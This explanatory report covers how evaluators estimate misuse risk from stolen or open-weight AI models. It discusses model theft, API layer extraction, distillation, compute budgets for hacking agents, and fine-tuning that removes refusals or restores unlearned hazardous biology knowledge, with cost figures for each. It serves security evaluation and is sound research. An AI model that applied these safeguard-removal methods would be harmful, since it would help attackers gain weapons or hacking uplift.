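RAND lists only two things that a thief still needs to use the model: the computing power to run it and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since it is much smaller and more employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with research ideas in general, which can leak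 through a conversation or a visible screen.

RAND's list is a minimum. The attacker also has to write or adapt software that divides the model among many chips and keeps it running. To build an agent that can break into networks, the attacker has to connect the model to tools, which the developer's products may include but the weights don't. Improving the model at a particular task requires suitable data and further training. The attacker also won't receive the developer's later improvements, so the stolen copy will gradually fall behind.

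### The cost of running a stolen model

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The model then fills about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A server with eight AI chips of 80 GB each holds 640 GB, so the thief needs two servers, which leave 280 GB for the text that the model is processing. Rental prices for chips differ between providers and change often. At an assumed $4.50 per chip-hour, the two servers cost

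16 × $4.50 = $72 an hour,

or about $1,700 a day and $52,000 for a 30-day month. The table shows how the monthly cost changes with the rental price and the size of the model. Some thieves could store each weight in half a byte, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Servers | At $2 per chip-hour | At $4.50 | At $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 500 GB | 1 | $12,000 | $26,000 | $52,000 |
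| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 2 | $23,000 | $52,000 | $104,000 |
| 3 trillion weights, one byte each | 3,000 GB | 5 | $58,000 | $130,000 | $259,000 |

At $72 an hour, an OC1 operation's entire budget would pay for 14 hours of running the trillion-weight model. An OC2 budget would pay for just under six days, and an OC3 budget for 19 months. A few hours may be enough to get answers to a list of questions, but not to carry out a long hacking campaign.

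A thief who works alone also makes poor use of the hardware. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than $5 per million tokens. To get the cost down to $5, the two rented servers would have to process 14.4 million tokens an hour, or 4,000 a second. A developer can keep its machines that busy by serving many customers at once. If the thief holds one conversation at a time and the model writes 50 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $400. Running many attempts in parallel lowers that cost, so an evaluator who gives the attacker a fixed number of chip-hours should allow parallel attempts.

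These figures cover only the rent, not the cost of the theft, the engineer's time, hours lost to setting up and fixing the system, or hiding from a rental company that checks its customers. But several people could share the rent, or the thief could use somebody else's hardware without paying.

Criminals already try to run AI at their victims' expense. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports on a decoy that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people looking for usable models or trying stolen access keys. One group sent it full instructions for an agent that would plan and carry out break-ins. These attackers wanted to use models that their victims were already running. To run a stolen trillion-weight model on a victim's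 hardware, a thief would need to find a victim with about sixteen large, connected chips, and the owner might soon notice that the chips were busy.

### Do the people who can steal a model need it?

Attackers who could steal well-guarded weights are rarely poor. A group able to defeat SL3 security would probably have at least the means of an OC3 operation and could pay $52,000 a month. A novice with $1,000 might gain a lot from an unguarded model but has almost no chance of stealing one. Attackers with stolen weights and little compute could therefore be so rare that evaluators don't need to test for them.

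Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses this argument for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on a recent version, explains that the CBRN thresholds concern models that could help low- to medium-resourced attackers. The company considers such attackers unlikely to pose much of a threat to the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind recommended security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL2 for models at the CBRN threshold, while accepting that a leak could be highly damaging. Google DeepMind adopted the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures.

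This reasoning works if the thief keeps the model. But SL2 is meant to stop one professional with $10,000, and a richer group that got past it could pass the weights on to the people the threshold is about. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a well-funded group has a 5% chance of stealing a model this year. The model would raise the group's own chance of carrying out a serious attack by only 1 percentage point, because it already has its own experts. If it keeps the model, the expected number of additional attacks is

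0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the group lets the weights out after a successful theft. A thousand people with little money would then try to use them, and the model would raise each one's chance of success by 4 points. The expected number of additional attacks through this route is

0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.04 = 0.2,

which is 400 times as many. Even if only one in twenty of those people could afford to run the model, the leak would still account for 20 times as many attacks as the thief.

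The 10% estimate is the hardest to defend. A state that steals a model to catch up with a rival has good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing it would give everyone else the same advantage and alert the developer. A criminal group may prefer to sell the model, and someone who wants to embarrass the developer may want to spread it as widely as possible. The estimate should therefore depend on the thief's motive, which RAND's scale doesn't include.

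### Insiders, resale and leaks

Insiders are the clearest example of people who could steal weights without being rich. They have far less money and hacking expertise than the criminal groups in OC3, but RAND puts them at that level because protecting against them takes a comparable investment. RAND also describes insiders as one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, which isn't designed to stop them. An employee with savings of $10,000 could run a stolen trillion-weight model for less than a week, but could also sell it or post it online.

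Resale spreads the cost of hardware across many users. If running the model costs a thief $52,000 a month and 200 customers split that equally, each pays $260. The customers need neither chips nor engineering skills, but they depend on a criminal who may cheat them, keep records of their requests or get arrested. A seller who hosts the model can keep the weights and cut customers off, so this kind of resale is easier to stop than a public leak.

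Public leaks have already happened. In its 2024 report, RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. Meta had shared its first Llama models with approved researchers in early 2023, and someone soon posted the weights online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required a break-in. The largest of those Llama models had 65 billion weights, which fit on a single 80 GB chip at one byte each. At the assumed rental price, running it would cost $108 a day, so many more people could use that model than could use a trillion-weight model today.

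A developer could also release weights by accident, for example by uploading the wrong file. The chance of this doesn't depend on any attacker's budget, so evaluators have to estimate it from the developer's procedures and past mistakes.

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and no confirmed case appears to have followed by late October 2026. Attackers have got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. In October 2026, thezvi reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #192* that red-teamers had gained access to Anthropic's Slack, the chat service its staff use, through weaknesses in other companies' products. Access to staff messages might help someone plan a theft of the weights, but it doesn't give them access to the weights themselves.

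The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A thief who kept the model and ran it privately might leave no sign. A public leak is much harder to miss, so the public record is better evidence about leaks than about secret theft.

### Separate tests for the thief and the user

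The chance of theft depends on the developer's security, and the harm afterward depends on the model and who ends up with it. An evaluator can assess the chance and the harm separately, using RAND's levels to describe the thief and Zhang's six attributes to describe the user.

In the first test, the developer stores a harmless file the same size as the weights, guards it the same way, and hires people to steal it. For SL3, RAND already recommends using an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. It also recommends testing for insider threats. The second test is a misuse evaluation in which participants receive a working copy of the model. The amounts below are examples.

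| Setting | Thief | Final user |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this person or group copy the weights? | What can this person do with a copy? |
| Attacker | Ten professionals, or one employee with ordinary access | One to four people who can run a model but not alter it |
| Money | $1 million for the team, almost nothing for the employee | $50,000, of which $40,000 is for chips |
| Time | Several months | One month |
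| What they receive | For the team, the design of the security system | A helpful-only model with no filters or monitoring |
| Comparison | Security before and after each new measure | The same kind of people with the best open-weight model |
| Result | Whether they get the file, how long it takes, and when the developer notices | Uplift on the harmful task |

Two servers cost $72 an hour in total, so $40,000 pays for about 555 hours, or 23 days. The helpful-only model represents a copy whose refusals someone else has already removed. A cheaper version of the test would give the user $1,000 and paid access to a copy that someone else runs. That user needs no technical skill beyond writing prompts, and the evaluator can ignore the cost of the servers.

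Evaluators should repeat the user test when a better open-weight model comes out, because the earlier comparison with open-weight models will be out of date. They should also repeat the theft test when the developer changes its security.

With the invented numbers above, the first test would help estimate the 5% chance of theft, and the second would help estimate the 4-point uplift. Neither can show whether a thief would pass the weights on. An evaluator would need evidence about motives and past leaks to judge that, and there are few cases to study.

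### Copying a model through its API

An attacker can also learn about a model's weights by querying it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the complete final layer of each of two small OpenAI models for under $20. This layer converts the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much larger model, would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the experiments beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

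They called this the first attack to extract precise, nontrivial information from such a model in commercial use. Even so, one layer is a small part of the whole. In the 65-billion-weight Llama model, the final layer connects 8,192 internal values to a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it contains

8,192 × 32,000 = 262 million weights,

or 0.4% of the total. An attacker can't run a model with the other 99.6% missing. Earlier methods could extract more of a network, but only from much smaller and simpler ones. The attack also needed detailed numerical information that some APIs supplied along with the model's answers. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block it or make it more expensive.

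Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. The attacker collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Developers also use this method legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes how distillation became a political dispute that year, when American companies accused foreign developers of copying their models and China rejected the claims. Some attackers buy records of other people's conversations with a model, so banning the attackers' own accounts wouldn't stop them. Technical flaws can also make distillation cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports one such flaw in OpenAI's service.

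Distillation can give an attacker with little compute a model small enough for them to run. The attacker has to spend compute on training first, though they can start from an open-weight model, and the result may be worse than the original. It also learns only from answers the original model gave, so any dangerous answers that the safeguards blocked are missing from its training data. An attacker who steals the weights can remove the model's refusals and still get those answers.

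## What a compute budget buys, from tens of dollars to millions

An attacker who has a model can pay to make it more useful by letting it work longer, running it more often, improving its instructions and tools, or fine-tuning it. Researchers have measured how much these options help at budgets from about a dollar to, in one study, more than a million. Most of the measurements concern hacking, because hacking exercises are cheap to repeat and easy to score.

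### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight chip-hours on H100s, a widely used AI chip. This cost less than $36. The attacker could use the time in any way but could get no outside help, such as an expert's hints or a stronger model. They ruled out outside help because it would make it hard to tell how much of the risk came from the model itself.

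The attacker started with an agent, a model connected to software that lets it run commands and read the results. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The agent worked on capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program. Wei and colleagues tested five ways to improve the agent.

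| Method | What changes | What eight chip-hours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing; the agent starts again | 33 attempts at each exercise, with up to 20 steps each |
| Longer attempts | The agent may take more steps before it has to stop | 5 attempts at each exercise, with up to 50 steps each |
| Prompt rewriting | After each failure, the model writes advice for the next attempt | 15 rounds |
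| Self-training | The attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at practice exercises | One round of training, then up to 3 attempts |
| Workflow redesign | The model proposes a new sequence of steps for the agent, and the attacker keeps the version that does best in practice | About 2 chip-hours per redesign, then up to 3 attempts |

Repeated attempts and prompt rewriting work only if the attacker can reset the target. Someone with a copy of a program on their own computer can attack it as often as they like. A live login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, so the attacker may get only one attempt. Wei and colleagues call the login page a "stateful" target and the local copy a "non-stateful" one. An attacker with only one attempt has to make it longer or prepare the agent beforehand. Longer attempts stopped helping at about 40 steps, partly because the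 agent tended to get stuck repeating the same command. Self-training, one form of preparation, used 7.1 of the eight chip-hours.

Wei and colleagues used 54 exercises for practice and 36 for the test. With one attempt of up to 20 steps, the original agent solved an average of 0.58 of the test exercises. When it could reset the target, the eight chip-hours raised this by more than 40%, to at least

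0.58 × 1.4 = 0.81.

Prompt rewriting helped most. It costs little more than retrying, since the model only has to write a short note after each failure. The $36 appears to cover the whole test, or about $1 per exercise.

The model improved after self-training on just 33 of its own successes. But when Wei and colleagues increased the number of passes through this data from five to ten, the model's solutions became less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

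### Measuring success over several attempts

Wei and colleagues scored repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it, an evaluator runs the agent *n* times on an exercise, counts the successes *c*, and asks how often a random selection of *k* of those runs would contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose 2 of 12 runs succeed and the attacker can afford five attempts. There are C(12, 5) = 792 ways to choose five runs, and C(10, 5) = 252 of them contain only failures. So

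pass@5 = 1 − 252 ÷ 792 = 0.68.

A simpler method would take 2/12 as the chance of success and calculate 1 − (10/12)^5 = 0.60, but on average this underestimates pass@k when there are few runs. The evaluator then averages pass@k over all the exercises.

That average can hide large differences between exercises. If the agent had a 58% chance on every exercise, it would solve 93% of them within three attempts. The budget allowed many more attempts than that, but the actual improvement was smaller, which suggests that the agent could not solve some of the exercises.

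The size of the improvement doesn't carry over to current models. The test had only 36 exercises, taken from a competition for high-school students. A model that already solves more than 71% of a test can't improve by 40%, because its score would exceed 100%. AISI found that, with only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest short-form hacking tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours.

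The criticism of how evaluators test agents has held up better. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations, including reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own models. Some evaluators had allowed repeated or longer attempts, but none had tried prompt rewriting, self-training or workflow redesign. At a minimum, Wei and colleagues want evaluators to keep increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped.

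### Longer runs

An attacker can also let the model work for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only with a budget above 10 million. An average run cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

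The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For example, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

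An attacker needs money but little skill to get these gains. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance by up to 59%. The person running them needed "no specific technical sophistication". A threat model for an unskilled attacker with a few hundred dollars should therefore allow for long runs.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* later measured the effect in hours of human work. It reports each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's short-form hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looked faster with the larger budget, as the trend among models released over the previous year was about 60%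 steeper.

At $10 for 50 million tokens, 2.5 million would cost about 50 cents. An evaluator who stops there has only simulated an attacker who spends 50 cents, and few real attackers have so little money. Tasks that would take a person longer need more tokens. AISI estimates thousands of tokens for a task that takes a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. At the same rate, the week-long task would cost at least $200, which a person with $1,000 could afford, though the model might still fail.

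### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker who can reset the target has to decide how to divide the budget. In AISI's example, 50 million tokens would pay for one long attempt with a 30% chance of success or 25 short ones with a 5% chance each. If the short attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.95^25 = 72%.

The short attempts look much better, but the 5% could mean that the model always solves one task in twenty within 2 million tokens and never solves the others. In that case, 25 short attempts at a task achieve no more than a single attempt.

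Some tasks require a minimum number of tokens in a single attempt. No model got through AISI's 32-step company network with a budget below 30 million tokens, and splitting that budget into fifteen attempts of 2 million tokens each would not have worked.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on several kinds of task. Separate short attempts helped most with questions the model could answer from knowledge and reasoning, and least with tasks such as programming, where it had to build up work over many steps. An evaluator who tests only one way of dividing the budget may therefore underestimate an attacker who chooses the better one.

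McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets. Results at small budgets show what people with fewer resources could do, and results at large budgets tell us more about well-resourced groups. Their own runs used simple methods and 5 to 30 million tokens on the non-hacking tests, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual number. They present their results as a lower bound because methods designed for a particular test might do better.

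### The price of a success

A criminal who wants a profit cares about the cost of each success, which Irregular proposes measuring as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget per attempt, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is usually a better guide to such an attacker than the highest success rate.

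In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents three times on each of 39 exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges taken from four competitions. They limited spending on each attempt, usually to $2.10. They also worked out how DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, would have done if they had stopped it at $0.80.

| Model | Limit per attempt | Success rate | Cost per successful attempt |
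|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94% | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86% | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76% | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76% | $1.06 |

The last column is total spending divided by the number of successful attempts. Kassianik and colleagues give figures about three times as high, apparently because they divided the cost of all three rounds by the number of exercises solved in an average round.

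The last few successes cost much more than the average. When the spending limit on V4 Flash rose from $0.80 to $2.10, the agent succeeded 12 more times and spent about $18 more. Each additional success cost about $1.53, more than four times the average at the lower limit. GPT-5.5 gained less than 3 points from the same increase because it solved most exercises for under $0.80.

The larger budget helped much less with defence, which Kassianik and colleagues tested by having the agents investigate records of past attacks. Doubling V4 Flash's limit to $4.20 raised its score on this test from 73.0% to only 73.9%. Searching the records carefully helped the agents more than searching them a lot. This result comes from one model on one old public test, so it's weak evidence that cheaper computation favours attackers.

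Some of the low scores reflect safeguards rather than the models' capability. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the account, Sol scored 87.2%, although other things may have changed between the runs. For an attacker who uses an API, the cost of getting past the safeguards comes on top of the prices in the table.

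### Recognising a success

Repeated attempts are much less useful to an attacker who can't tell which one worked. A hacker usually can tell, because the password opens the account or the stolen file arrives, but someone with 25 different answers to a biology question may have no idea which is right.

One way to choose without a check is to take a vote: ask the model the same question many times and use the most common answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With 25 answers, the right one wins the vote only 15% of the time, so voting makes things worse. If the attacker can check each answer, the chance that at least one is right is

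1 − 0.6^25,

which is more than 99.999%. Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one.

OpenAI found that more votes did not raise the score of its open-weight model gpt-oss on multiple-choice questions about biology. The questions covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting at different stages of creating a biological threat. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) shows the same pattern on a harmless task, organising scattered information. Two ways of combining three runs changed the score by −0.2 and +0.5 points, while choosing the best run using the reference answer added 4.5 points.

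Some of the gains from larger budgets also depend on the evaluator telling the model whether it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues ran their non-hacking tests both with this feedback and without it, when they told the model only that its answer had been saved. The feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on a programming test. In the hacking tests, the models always learned whether they had succeeded. AISI reports that on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

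A high pass@k score therefore means more for hacking than for biology. To check a laboratory protocol, an attacker has to carry it out, which takes materials, time and skill. If one check costs $2,000 and takes three weeks, a person with $10,000 and four months can test five protocols, even if the model wrote a thousand for less than $100. The evaluator should limit k to the number of answers the attacker can check.

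Hackers also face limits when they can't practise on a copy. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach 75% on professional-level hacking exercises. It fitted the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where *p* is the chance of success on the first attempt and α shows how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means that they tend to fail in the same way. For illustration, take *p* = 20%. Independent attempts would pass 75% at the seventh try, while α = 0.31 would require about 370. OpenAI considered hundreds of attempts feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws, but thought they would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

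### Removing refusals and restoring knowledge

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals cheaply because the model already contains the withheld knowledge. Adding a capability the model lacks is much harder because the attacker needs suitable data and a way to score the results, and may need far more computation.

Some developers try to make fine-tuning less useful to attackers by removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model itself. The table shows the results for three of the methods on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology,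 where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning brought back nearly all the knowledge that representation rerouting had suppressed, so an evaluator who tried only prompts might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. Che and colleagues used at most 16 fine-tuning steps (updates to the weights) and 128 examples. On a model of this size, that probably takes minutes on one rented chip and costs a few dollars at most. Tamper attack resistance held up better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model's output often wasn't fluent.

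Evaluators can also use fine-tuning attacks to test models that will stay behind an API. Nobody can try every prompt, so prompt tests may miss a jailbreak that someone finds later. Che and colleagues compared the best fine-tuning attack with the best prompt attack on 65 versions of the model, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64. When AISI tried prompt attacks that most of the research team had not seen, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60.

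Fine-tuning the model gives the evaluator a safety margin. If the model does badly even after fine-tuning, an attacker who can only write prompts will probably do badly too. If it does well, the result is harder to interpret, because an attacker with only API access may never find a prompt that works as well as fine-tuning. The results come from one small model, so other models may need a different margin.

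### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a developer never trains the model on dangerous material, fine-tuning has less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, with no visible loss of other abilities.

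O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps and about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful text, but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

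The report of this result includes the size of the attack, so readers can estimate what kind of attacker it covers. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. At an assumed $4.50 per chip-hour, it cost

2 × 17 × $4.50 = $153.

A person with $1,000 could pay for several times as much training, so the test doesn't show that the filter would stop everyone even in Zhang's lowest budget tier. Training a larger model on the same amount of text would cost more, since computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with one trillion weights, the estimate rises about 145-fold, to some $22,000. But a larger model might learn the missing material from less text, and computation keeps getting cheaper.

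Whatever the attacker's training budget, filtering is weak when the missing information is supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. An attacker could also give the model a search tool to find the information. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall results. None of the models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

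O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the text could also read it without the model. If so, the uplift may be small. A novice might still benefit if the model explains a paper they couldn't understand, so an evaluator would need to compare people who have both the papers and the model with people who have only the papers.

### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested for the risk from a much richer attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so the test can still show what releasing gpt-oss adds to the attacker's capabilities.

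Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI planned to release, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. They first rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its other abilities intact. For biology, they also trained it to browse the web and answer specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

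To assess how capable the altered model was in absolute terms, they then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. To assess how much risk the altered model added beyond existing open-weight models, they compared it with the Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

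| Area | Effect of the fine-tuning | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | Large gains on many tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Level or slightly ahead on three tests, clearly ahead on one |
| Biology, outside tests by SecureBio | Not stated separately | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
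| Hacking exercises | Small gain, within the margin of error | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | None solved without hints | None solved by o3 either | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser. The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the original model had never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either, because the model did not use it in 74% of attempts and got useful information from it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time or giving up too soon. Other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points.

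The seven-figure budget therefore seems to have bought little that a poorer attacker couldn't get. People regularly publish versions of open-weight models with refusals removed, and anyone can connect a model to a browser. But Wallace and colleagues didn't report results at several budgets, so the study can't show what $1,000 or $50,000 would have achieved. They also may not have found the best way to spend the money. They acknowledge that their specialist datasets were small and their tools simple, and that training the model on the biology text OpenAI had filtered out might have helped more.

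OpenAI had removed some dangerous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. This had no clear effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly, which may explain why their models lost more knowledge. The two results aren't directly comparable, because gpt-oss is far larger and can reason through a problem before answering.

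Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, so they compared its worst case with its rivals' ordinary performance. Suppose gpt-oss scores 60 after fine-tuning and a rival scores 57 without it. Gpt-oss appears to add 3 points, but if the same training would raise the rival to 62, gpt-oss adds nothing. The uneven comparison probably overstated the added risk, which makes it a cautious basis for release, but it also understated how dangerous the existing models could become. Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this by including a commercial research tool that they believed used DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

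OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't substantially advance what was possible. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. Because the study states the attacker's budget, skills and limits, a critic can ask whether someone with $20 million, or a better dataset, would get a different result.

The hacking findings already describe an earlier generation of models. In the summer of 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of the five simulated networks without hints. A year later, AISI found an open-weight model that roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's own 32-step network. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued.

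### Budgets, gains and attackers

The rows below come from different models and tests, so they can't be added together or treated as points on one curve. They exclude the costs of hosting a large stolen model and getting past a developer's safeguards.

| Budget | What it paid for | Result | Attacker who could do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt | Longer hacking attempts with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Success rose from 76% to 86% | One person with an ordinary account and a ready-made agent |
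| A few dollars at most (estimate) | Up to 16 fine-tuning steps on Llama-3-8B | Recovered most of the biology knowledge that the best unlearning method had suppressed | One person who can fine-tune, or anyone who downloads the result |
| About $10 per attempt, on average | Up to 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks | Solved about 8% more of all the tasks than a budget of 10 million tokens did | One person with a few hundred dollars and a ready-made agent |
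| Under $36 | Eight chip-hours to improve a Qwen2.5 agent | Success rose from 0.58 to at least 0.81 on school-level exercises | One person who can build software around a model |
| About $150 (estimate) | 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on a small model with filtered training data | The model substantially resisted | One person who can fine-tune and has suitable text |
| Millions of dollars (assumed) | Reinforcement learning on gpt-oss | Large gains on many biology tests, little or none in hacking | An organisation with machine-learning experts that can't train such a model from scratch |

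## Testing with people who stand in for the attacker

Evaluators can measure uplift directly with uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. They recruit people who resemble the attacker and assign them to the two groups at random, so that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. Both groups get the same time limit and the same task, a harmless substitute for part of the attack. The evaluators state the main outcome in advance, because otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report whichever came out best.

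Each of these choices except random assignment involves an assumption about the attacker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's trial of an unreleased model, for which the company stated many of its assumptions. Participants wrote plans for attacks with CBRN weapons, but nobody carried them out.

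| Choice | What it assumes about the attacker | Setting in Amazon's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | What the attacker already knows | At least one relevant college-level course but no completed degree in the subject (no minimum for nuclear) |
| Tools without the model | What help the attacker could get anyway | Internet search |
| Time limit | How long the attacker will work | Six hours to write a plan |
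| Resources | What the attacker can buy | $7,500, or $75,000 in the nuclear case |
| Task | Which parts of the attack the model might ease | A written plan, with the weapon and target already chosen |
| Outcome | How much improvement matters | Experts' scores, with a minimum difference set in advance |

The people writing the plans bought nothing, so the $7,500 limited only what they could include. Amazon recognised that a real attacker might have months, so it told the experts who scored the plans not to penalise brief notes if the writer could clearly have added the details with more time. This instruction makes up for the limited time to write, but not for what an attacker might learn over those months.

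Trial participants also differ from real attackers in their motives, incentives and constraints, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running them. A student paid by the hour may give up sooner than someone who has planned an attack for a year.

Amazon's trial had 527 participants, although the published group sizes add up to 531. One group planned with the model and another without it. A third group planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts judged that 19% to 69% of the model-assisted work for each type of weapon contained expert-level instruction. But Gupta and colleagues found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, mainly among people who had the model from the start. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a repeat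 test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

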